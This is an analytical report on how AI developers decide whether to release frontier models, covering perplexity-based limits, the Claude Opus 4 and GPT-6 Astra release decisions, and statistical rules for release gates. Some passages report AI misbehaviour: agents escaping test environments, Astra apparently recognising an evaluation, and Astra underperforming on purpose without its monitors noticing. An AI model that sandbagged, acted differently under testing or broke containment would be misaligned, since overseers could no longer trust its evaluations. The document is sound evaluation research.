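In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's own measurements and argued for perplexity as a shared metric. He proposed that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to the methods that monitor a model's written reasoning (quoted at length in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities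 when log-perplexity falls to between about 0.68 and 0.7, but he doesn't know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them.

The best argument for the proposal is that a limit on general progress, unlike a capability threshold, doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the danger. Pachocki also expects models to become more aware of evaluations, which would make other tests less reliable. The drawback is that nobody knows which loss corresponds to which danger. A developer could use the limit to decide when to pause and investigate, but couldn't use the loss to estimate the probability that a model has crossed a biology threshold.

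In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal and released Anthropic's loss curve in return, but found three drawbacks in basing limits on loss. The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it practises tasks and gets feedback. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5, as 凤凰网科技 reports. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to a similar gap in capability between GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were also close.

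Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining loss, though they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so pretraining loss may be more informative about current models than it was about those of 2024.

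The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers can manipulate the measure. They could change the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, with almost no downside. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example: a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick but might miss subtler ones. Some changes, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, would also make it unclear what counts as cheating.

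The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models develop unintended goals or behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

It is uncertain how much a limit would slow progress. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that the capability of open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still rises about half as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 to 75 per cent. If leading closed models behaved the same way, a limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. It might do less, because companies would put more effort into unrestricted methods.

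Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose one company's model has a loss of 0.90 per token and uses 1.2 tokens per word, and another's has a loss of 0.72 and uses 1.5. Both have a loss of 1.08 per word, so they predict text equally well, but a lower limit of 0.8 per token would stop only the second. Measuring loss per word or per character on the same text would remove this distortion. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for this, but note that Pachocki names nobody to enforce the limit.

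Larsen and colleagues would still support the proposal, mainly because it would provide more time. They worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and could then advance very quickly once someone relaxed or broke the limit. They would prefer a rule that also restricted this build-up.

Kaplan recommends tracking three separate measures alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first would fill the largest gap in Pachocki's measure because it includes the gains from reinforcement learning. None of the three replaces a test of whether the model can help with a particular weapon, so a developer would still need its capability thresholds at release.

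| Rule | What developers compare | How results become one finding | Who decides | Limit on crossing probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Model with each capability threshold | Staff must show a safe distance, or the model counts as over | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Model with four thresholds, one partly based on the pace of progress | Argument for each threat, then an overall assessment | The same two, sometimes with the board and Trust | None |
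| Google, version 3.1 | Model with alert thresholds, then tracked and critical levels | Tests and expert analysis for each level | Internal governance bodies | None; "very unlikely" in one condition |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (under revision) | Model with High and Critical thresholds in three domains | Judgement on all evidence; for Critical cyber, either condition is enough | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | None |
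| xAI, August 2025 | Average answer and dishonesty rates with fixed limits | Both rates must be below their limits | xAI | None |
| Magic, 2024 | Score on one coding benchmark with 50 per cent | A higher score triggers dangerous-capability tests | Magic | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Each risk with the developer's own tiers | Judgement on each risk and on overall risk, with a safety margin | Developer, under EU supervision | None; risk estimates can be qualitative |
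| California's SB 53 | Model with the developer's own thresholds | Developer chooses and publishes its method | Developer | None |
| Pachocki's proposal | Pretraining loss and other measures with shared limits | Developers stop at a limit until they reach a safety milestone | Not specified | None |

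## Two release decisions: Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic and OpenAI have each had to decide what to do with a model near a capability threshold, and neither had stated a limit on the probability that the model had crossed it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a weapons threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after concluding that the model had crossed a cyber threshold. The companies published enough results to estimate roughly what they would have decided if they had used a mean score or a crossing probability.

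### The tests of Claude Opus 4

The threshold was the ability to give people with a basic technical background significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include tighter security against model theft and filters that block a narrow range of harmful answers. Anthropic's earlier models had all run under the weaker ASL-2 protections.

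In the system card, the report that accompanied the model, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A high score on a rule-in test is evidence that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic mostly used rule-out tests because rule-in tests are harder to run and typically need trials with people. The table shows Anthropic's biology tests for ASL-3.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 | Outcome |
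|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with and without the model | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | Below both lines |
| Expert red-teaming | None; experts wrote a report | More risk at some steps, critical errors at others | Left to judgement |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% (best of five) | Above both lines |
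| Long virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 72% (pass@5) | Between the lines |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Higher than the experts | Above the line |
| Weapons knowledge | At least expert level on 27 of 33 questions | 17 of 33 | Below the line |
| Evading DNA screening | A complete, working design for at least one pathogen | None | Below the line |
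| Four LAB-Bench tasks | Human level on all four | Three of four | Below the line |

The two results above the threshold were weaker evidence than they look. One was on the Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic considered saturated because Claude Sonnet 3.7, released under ASL-2, had already beaten the experts on it. The other was a best-of-five score on a single task. The reassuring results had weaknesses too. For example, Anthropic considered the human marking of the weapons questions unreliable.

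A mean-score gate would have cleared Opus 4 or stopped it depending on which thresholds Anthropic chose. Four rows have numerical scores that we can divide by their thresholds: the planning trial, the two virology tasks and the weapons questions. Opus 4's scores averaged 77 per cent of the threshold using the higher values (5 times and 80 per cent) and 116 per cent using the lower ones (2.8 times and 50 per cent).

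### What the planning trial implied

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. People with only basic internet resources scored 25 per cent on average (± 13). Those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 per cent (± 13). Those with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model Anthropic was releasing at the same time, scored 42 per cent (± 11).

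The uplift was therefore 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Both are below 2.8, so a release rule that compared the averages with that threshold would have cleared both models.

The crossing probability gives a different answer. The next table shows the estimated probability that the true uplift was above 2.8, assuming bell curves and about nine people per group. The estimate depends on what the ± figures measure.

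| If the ± figures are | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations between participants | 29% | 1% |
| 95% intervals for the averages | 36% | 7% |
| Standard errors of the averages | 43% | 23% |

A gate with a 10 per cent limit would have stopped Opus 4 in all three cases and cleared Sonnet 4 in two of them. Anthropic made the same distinction, applying ASL-3 to Opus 4 and leaving Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. These estimates account only for chance differences between participants, not for uncertainty about whether 2.8 was the right threshold or how well a written plan predicts success in a laboratory.

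Every participant's plan also contained critical failures. This is reassuring, but the groups were small. Even if all ten people in a group produce plans with critical failures, up to 26 per cent of similar people might still produce a plan without one, at 95 per cent confidence.

### Safeguards without a finding

Anthropic cited the planning trial most directly, calling Opus 4's result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". Expert judgement supported the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that some outside red-teamers found that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

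However, the results may not have changed the decision, because after releasing Sonnet 3.7 Anthropic had decided to apply the stronger protections to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet shown that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready early and start improving them. This plan covered only the most advanced model, so the release of Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if Opus 4's results had been lower.

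Clearing Sonnet 4 also involved judgement. The model scored 55 and 64 per cent on the two virology tasks, between the two thresholds, where Anthropic calls for further evaluation. Anthropic cleared it mainly because red-teamers found it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and because its uplift in the planning trial was smaller.

Anthropic also had to rule out the next level, ASL-4, which concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes. Opus 4 scored clearly below the rule-out threshold on four of six computational biology tasks, and an outside expert thought it unlikely to help specialists to a worrying degree. On a test of creative biology, it averaged 0.45, close to Sonnet 3.7's 0.41. Taking the best of 30 answers to each question would have raised its score to 0.81, but Anthropic preferred the mean because an attacker could not tell which answer was right. For the virology tasks, however, Anthropic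 reported the best of five attempts.

Anthropic never published a probability that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It said that its best estimates of real-world uplift relied on a probabilistic model, but gave no figures from that model. *Activating ASL3 protections* says that Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections and might remove them if further tests showed that it didn't.

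A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. A developer that says a model has crossed a threshold is claiming that the probability of this is close to 100 per cent, but it can treat the model as if it had crossed when the probability is merely too high to ignore.

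### What outsiders could check in Anthropic's case

Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and found that only Anthropic had reported a human uplift trial. Outsiders could also look up the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, including the human scores that Anthropic used as thresholds.

They could not check the most important result, the planning trial. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) objected that Anthropic did not explain the marking scheme or where the thresholds of 2.8 and 5 times the control group's average came from. They also asked how anyone could score five times an average of 25 per cent, which would be 125 per cent. If scores are capped at 100 per cent, no result could have reached the upper threshold with that control group.

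Anthropic says it withholds some thresholds and results because they are sensitive. It shares the full assessment with its outside testers. Ho and Berg accept that secrecy is sometimes justified, but doubt that it explains missing details such as the range of possible scores. They add that companies have an incentive to under-report dangerous abilities. They still judge the stronger safeguards largely justified, because the available tests could not rule out the danger.

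### From doubt to release in 27 days

OpenAI's decision about Astra followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later. The company then paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, although Astra had played no part in the incident.

On 6 August, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, and announced this the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests. It also planned further tests with government agencies and safety organisations.

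*OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the OpenAI safety researcher Boaz Barak, who was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution". But it also notes that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, so the company was relying on containment that had repeatedly failed.

OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. On 1 September, it announced that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released Astra two days later and restricted access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

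### Average scores for Astra

OpenAI's evidence included averages over many tasks and individual successes against real software. The table gives the averages for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most figures are from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which compiled OpenAI's results, and the Sandbox Bench figures are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
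| ExploitBench (exploiting known flaws) | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench with flaws from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| ExploitGym (exploiting known flaws) | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (finding flaws) | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| SRE-Bench (analysing programs without source code) | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Sandbox Bench (breaking out of restricted software) | 45.5% | 4.5% |
| Average of the six | 66.7% | 43.3% |

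The perfect score on ExploitBench is the least informative figure in the table. The test covers 41 known flaws in one browser component and gives the model five attempts at each. OpenAI suspects that some of the answers were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then succeeded by using a different published flaw from memory.

OpenAI therefore built a new version with 20 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra's score fell to 39 per cent. If we count each flaw as an independent task, the 95 per cent interval runs from 18 to 60 per cent. A gate with a 50 per cent cut-off would have stopped Astra's release under the old version and allowed it under the new one, even though the new one is the better test.

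The six-test average has the same problem. A cut-off of 50 per cent would have stopped Astra and cleared Sol, matching OpenAI's classification of the two models, but a cut-off of 70 per cent would have cleared both. OpenAI published no numerical cut-off for any of its cyber tests, so the results give no reason to prefer 50 per cent to 70.

OpenAI does publish lines for biology. Astra was above the line on three of the four tests for the High threshold, and OpenAI treated it as High. On one of those three, Astra passed the line of 80 per cent only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which raised its score from 63 to 90 per cent. Without that adjustment, a developer could make a model look less capable by training it to refuse more often.

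### Individual successes against real targets

While being tested on the new version of ExploitBench, Astra found two previously unreported flaws and used them in its attacks. This is existence-type evidence, meaning a single verified success shows that the model can do something, however often it fails elsewhere. The score of 39 per cent does not indicate that Astra found or used these flaws.

OpenAI's experts then tested Astra on widely used, well-defended software. They supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but could not give the model ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. At their request, Astra adapted the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, it found new flaws in an operating system and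 produced a working attack within 12 hours.

OpenAI says that its investigation as a whole led to the Critical finding. But the tests on real software are more important evidence than ExploitBench because they come much closer to the threshold's wording. The threshold concerns previously unknown flaws and new kinds of attack on hardened systems. ExploitBench uses known flaws, so even a perfect score could not show that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI never gave a probability, but its wording changed from "cannot rule out" in August to "we believe" in September.

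A few successes don't fully establish the finding either, because the threshold requires success against "many" systems. OpenAI describes two targets in its expert-led tests but doesn't say whether it tried others. If it tried only those two, and Astra succeeded against both, a uniform prior gives an 88 per cent probability that Astra would succeed against more than half of similar targets. If it tried five and Astra succeeded against two, the probability is 34 per cent. Existence-type evidence can therefore mislead when a developer reports its successes without saying how many attempts it made.

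The outside testing company Irregular did report the total number of challenges in its own tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. It solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. It also found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top category.

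Irregular's result seems to conflict with OpenAI's. One possible reason is that OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. The two may also have meant different things by "hardened". Seven failures are weak evidence, since they are consistent with a success rate of up to 35 per cent. If OpenAI's successes are genuine, Astra can break into such targets, and Irregular's failures only limit how often it can do so.

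### Releasing a model over the threshold

OpenAI could release Astra at the Critical level because its leadership judged the safeguards good enough, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. The safeguards had to address both people misusing the model and the model taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

OpenAI reports that, under its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests for working demonstrations of a flaw, compared with 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders. OpenAI planned to start advanced cyber work with a small group of testers and later extend it through Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could also interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity.

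OpenAI cited another average as evidence for the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Other safeguards, such as monitoring, should reduce that chance. OpenAI also measured how well Astra withstood repeated attempts, which is more relevant to the risk from a determined attacker.

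Outsiders could read Irregular's separate report and compare scores on the public benchmarks. They could not repeat the tests on real software, because OpenAI withheld the product names while the flaws might still be open to attack. The companies and volunteers who maintain the software received reports of the flaws and could confirm them. OpenAI kept its full safeguards report private.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, accepted the Critical finding but did not take the perfect ExploitBench score at face value. He objected mainly to OpenAI's claims about Astra's behaviour. In a simulated test with tempting targets outside the assigned task, Sol had tried to reach them 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI presented this as progress, but Mowshowitz suspected that Astra had recognised the test, and argued that a sudden fall to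 zero was more worrying than a partial one.

On 9 September, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of these limits, stating that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It had also found that Astra, when instructed to underperform on tests, could do so without its monitors detecting it. This weakens the conclusion that the model is below the Critical threshold in biology, which rests on four low scores, because a model can fail a test on purpose. The Critical cyber finding is unaffected because a model can't fake a working attack on real software.

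## Choosing the decision rule

Anthropic and OpenAI each acted on a possible threshold crossing without stating how probable it had to be to justify action. A developer can work out that minimum probability by comparing the harm of releasing a dangerous model with the harm of holding back a safe one.

### From costs to a limit

Let C be the cost of holding back a safe model and L the cost of releasing a dangerous one. If the crossing probability is p, releasing the model has an expected cost of pL and holding it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Holding is the cheaper choice when

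p > C / (C + L)

If a dangerous release and a needless hold are equally bad, the limit on the probability that the model is dangerous is 50 per cent. If a dangerous release is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1 per cent. Only the ratio matters, so a developer has to say how many needless holds would be as bad as one dangerous release, but doesn't have to put a monetary value on an epidemic. Kaur derives the same rule for red-team results.

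Medical researchers developed the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Doctors have not widely adopted it, because its limits often seem implausibly far from the ones they follow in practice. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the limit as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. The formula for releasing a model is the same, with L in place of B and C in place of H. Some patients give harm from treatment more weight than harm from the disease, so two people with the same evidence can reasonably have different limits.

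The planning trial implied a 29 to 43 per cent probability that Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold. Here, C was the cost of unnecessary safeguards rather than of a hold. Even at 29 per cent, safeguards were worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model without them would have been at least 2.5 times as bad as adding them needlessly. Claude Sonnet 4's probability was between 1 and 23 per cent, so the ratio needed to justify safeguards was about 3 at the top of that range and 99 at the bottom.

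Most real decisions include a middle option, such as releasing the model with safeguards. Suppose a dangerous release causes a loss of 1,000 units and a needless hold causes a loss of 100. If the only choices are to release or hold, holding is better when the crossing probability is above 9 per cent. Suppose safeguards add a loss of 5 units but prevent 90 per cent of the harm. An ordinary release is then best below 0.6 per cent, a release with safeguards between 0.6 and 47 per cent, and a hold above 47 per cent. If the safeguards prevent only half the harm, a hold is best above 16 per cent. A developer therefore needs to know how well its safeguards work almost as much as it needs to know the crossing probability.

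Early access for defenders is another middle option. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a release as a game between a defender and an attacker. A public release gives both the new model, while a pre-release gives it only to the defender and leaves the attacker one generation behind. Pre-release was the better strategy at every cost examined, because the gain came from the defender's lead over the attacker, not from the level of ability they shared.

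When there are several thresholds, the loss from a missed crossing may differ between them. Ziosi and colleagues say it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable, and note that some industries let a reduction in one risk offset an increase in another. If losses can be added together, the cost rule gives an answer. Each crossing probability is multiplied by its loss, and the model should be held if the total exceeds the expected cost of a hold. Suppose the loss from a missed biology crossing is 200 times that from a needless hold, and the loss from a missed cyber crossing is five times that from a needless hold. A model with a 1 per cent probability of each crossing should be held, although its probability of crossing at least one threshold is at most 2 per cent. A model with a probability of 0.1 per cent for biology and 10 per cent for cyber can be released.

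### When a cut-off on the mean gives the same decisions

For each cost ratio, the next table gives the highest score that still allows release if the threshold is a true success rate of 50 per cent, the tasks are independent and the prior is uniform.

| Dangerous release ÷ needless hold | Limit on crossing probability | Highest passing score, 20 tasks | Highest passing score, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
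| 1 | 50% | 10 (50%) | 100 (50%) |
| 9 | 10% | 7 (35%) | 90 (45%) |
| 19 | 5% | 6 (30%) | 88 (44%) |
| 99 | 1% | 4 (20%) | 83 (41.5%) |

If a test measures one ability, keeps the same tasks, and has a known precision, a developer can take its cut-off score from a table like this and make exactly the same decisions as it would by calculating probabilities each time.

A fixed cut-off on the mean score stops working when two models with the same score have different crossing probabilities. Suppose Model E solves nine of 20 biology tasks and one of 20 cyber tasks, while Model F solves five of each. Both have a mean score of 25 per cent. If the threshold in each domain is 50 per cent, the probability that E has crossed at least one is about 33 per cent, and for F it is below 3 per cent. A developer that limits this probability to 5 per cent should hold E and release F, but any cut-off on the mean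 score would treat them the same. A fixed cut-off also fails if someone adds easy tasks, if results within task families become more strongly correlated, or if the evaluators suspect that the model failed on purpose.

### The burden of proof

A decision rule can treat a model as dangerous until tests rule that out, or as safe until tests show otherwise. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review, reports that Righetti assumes policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, whereas Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk sectors commonly do.

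The choice affects how much testing a developer will want to do. Suppose the threshold is again 50 per cent, and a safe model has a true success rate of 30 per cent and a dangerous one 60 per cent. Under a presumption of danger, the developer may release a model only if its probability of crossing the threshold is below 5 per cent, whereas under a presumption of safety, the developer must hold it back only if that probability is above 95 per cent.

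| Tasks | Chance of releasing the safe model if the gate presumes danger | Chance of releasing the dangerous model if the gate presumes safety |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 92% |
| 20 | 61% | 75% |
| 200 | Over 99% | 11% |

A developer that wants to release its model benefits from running a larger test under the first gate but a smaller one under the second. Under the cost rule, the second gate's 95 per cent limit is also right only if a needless hold is 19 times as bad as releasing a dangerous model, which is a strange assumption.

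Presuming danger can require a lot of testing. Kaur considers a regulator that regards an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as a delay and initially thinks a model's harmful-output rate is equally likely to be one in 100 or one in 200. The regulator would need 915 prompts without a single harmful output to favour the lower rate strongly enough to approve release. If both rates were a hundred times lower, it would need 92,097.

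Making a test better at telling dangerous models from safe ones costs less than running more trials. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. Each failed campaign then divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine, so three independent failures would satisfy the same regulator. If the campaign also succeeds against 85 per cent of safe models, five failures divide the odds by only about eight. Evaluators can measure the success rate against dangerous models by trying the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

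Running more tasks also can't settle every question about whether a model is too weak to be dangerous. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what a developer must show to argue that it is. A red team must find the main routes to harm and design tasks that any model able to follow those routes could do. The model must fail those tasks even after further training on them, and that training must be known to draw out hidden ability. The model must also stay incapable during deployment, and the red team must be about as good as real attackers at finding routes to harm. A developer could run thousands of tasks and still miss the route an attacker would take.

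### Repeated testing

Suppose a safe model faces ten independent checks, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A rule that stops a release after any alarm will therefore hold back many safe models.

Stricter checks reduce false alarms but miss more dangerous models. Suppose each check has 20 tasks and raises an alarm at 10 or more successes. A safe model with a true success rate of 30 per cent triggers an alarm in about 5 per cent of checks, and a dangerous model with a rate of 60 per cent triggers one in 87 per cent. Raising the cut-off to 12 reduces the chance of any false alarm in 10 checks from about 40 per cent to 5 per cent, but each check then detects the dangerous model only 60 per cent of the time. Evaluators would do better to keep the cut-off at 10 and confirm each alarm by applying it again to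 20 new tasks. The chance of a confirmed false alarm in 10 checks is then about 2 per cent, and the two rounds together detect the dangerous model 76 per cent of the time.

Evaluators who search for many kinds of bad behaviour can limit the expected share of their reported findings that are false, as in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026). This protects a developer from chasing false findings, but it doesn't limit how many real dangers the evaluators miss.

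A dangerous model can also pass by chance if a developer keeps submitting new versions until one passes. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) studies this problem for AI systems that analyse data. If each unacceptable version has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is again 40 per cent. Reusing the same test makes the problem worse. In the extreme case, a version could answer every stored test case correctly and everything else incorrectly.

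Sun and colleagues' remedy is to test each version on new data and divide a fixed error budget among all future versions. Version r gets a share of 6/(π²r²), and the shares never add up to more than one. With a total budget of 5 per cent, the first version may have a 3 per cent chance of passing wrongly, the second 0.8 per cent and the tenth 0.03 per cent. In two experiments, the analysts' error rates reached 9.8 and 18.3 per cent without this procedure and stayed below 5 per cent with it. But Sun and colleagues could easily simulate new data, whereas experts have to write new dangerous-capability tasks. The shrinking shares could still be used in a release gate, so that a developer has to provide stronger evidence with every new attempt.

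### A simulation of late detection

A gate also has to detect a crossing in time. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models an AI system whose danger rises steadily on a scale from 0 to 10. Evaluators have tests for different levels of danger, and they use the highest level detected as their estimate instead of an average because they want to notice new dangers as early as possible.

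The tests detect danger at a rate r per unit of the scale. If r is constant, the chance that evaluators have still missed a crossing is e^(−rd) when the system is a distance d past the threshold. Once danger is well above zero, they underestimate it by about 1/r on average.

With the threshold at 5, evaluators with a high detection rate noticed the crossing after half a time step on average, compared with one and a half steps for evaluators with a quarter of that rate. The second group missed the crossing altogether only 8 per cent of the time, but this rose to about 40 per cent when testing became sparse above level 6. If the threshold was in the sparsely tested region, both groups missed it more than 80 per cent of the time. Evaluators who tested only near the threshold couldn't see the danger approaching. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between the current frontier and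 higher levels.

The simulations also include competition between companies, which reduces spending on new tests as models become more valuable. The estimates look accurate at first because the early tests still work, but they fall far behind the true values just after models cross the threshold. Nobody could predict this error from a developer's good record on past models.

All the numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that tests never raise false alarms, so any error in the maximum makes it too low. In practice, the highest of many noisy results may well be too high, so anyone who uses the maximum to decide on a release has to check each alarming result.

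### The case against probability gates

The strongest published criticism concerns risk thresholds, which limit the probability of harm itself. Koessler and colleagues compare AI with industries that already use such thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

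AI developers have few past incidents on which to base risk estimates, and they don't know how many malicious users exist or what those users can do. Koessler and colleagues accept that risk thresholds are better in principle, because they concern harm directly and let developers apply the same standard to different dangers. But they recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions primarily on the latter. Until risk estimates become more reliable, they should inform a decision but not determine it.

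Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to translate companies' thresholds into expected harm and reached a similar position. For cyber, they started with an estimate of $500 billion a year in worldwide damage, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but they chose most of the other inputs as illustrations. For biology, they found too little evidence to propose any number.

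A crossing probability is easier to estimate than a probability of harm, because it concerns only what the model can do. The cost rule still involves some of the difficulty of estimating harm, though, since L depends on how often a dangerous model would lead to a catastrophe.

Critics can also point out that nobody has a record of how accurate crossing probabilities are, and that building one would take a long time. Suppose a developer gives 20 models a 1 per cent crossing probability each, and all 20 turn out to be safe. If the true probability had been 10 per cent each, there would still have been a 12 per cent chance of all 20 being safe.

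A developer may also be tempted to produce a convenient figure by choosing a favourable prior, panel of experts or way of pooling their estimates. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set averaged 1.54, the second-highest score among 98 statements. The experts were much less sure that thresholds should be numerical, and about a third neither agreed nor disagreed.

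Finally, a numerical limit can make a value judgement look like a technical result. Such judgements vary widely across established industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

### What a fixed cut-off leaves unstated

A fixed cut-off still involves these judgements. Suppose a developer releases any model that scores 40 per cent or less, with the threshold at 50 per cent and a uniform prior. On a 20-task test, this rule makes sense only if a dangerous release is no more than about four times as bad as a needless hold. On a 200-task test, the ratio can be as high as about 400. Moving from 20 tasks to 200 therefore changes the implied limit about a hundredfold, though the developer may never have considered either figure.

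In medicine, intuitive thresholds for treatment can be far from calculated ones. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies that asked health workers how probable tuberculosis would have to be before they treated it. In Rwanda, 28 respondents gave an average of 52.5 per cent. The threshold calculated from their own estimates of the harms was 2.8 per cent, or 11.9 per cent after including cost and the regret of treating someone needlessly. The gap doesn't prove that their intuition is wrong, since the calculation may leave out things that matter to doctors, but researchers needed both numbers to examine it.

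Company policies contain similar unexplained choices. The Future of Life Institute finds that xAI did not tie its numerical limits of August 2025 to any threat scenario or to particular safeguards. It also finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explained how it had defined its thresholds in the policies then in force.

Developers can also manipulate mean scores by adding tasks that no model can solve, counting refusals as failures or keeping a test that suits their model. If a developer publishes the assumptions behind a crossing probability, outsiders can at least recalculate it with another prior or cost ratio. Kaur proposes a reporting template that includes the cost ratio, the prior odds, the number of independent trials and the correlation between them. But in a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful cases and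 trials.

Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps of an attack, so that no one assessor controls the total estimate. This would make it harder to produce a low estimate deliberately.

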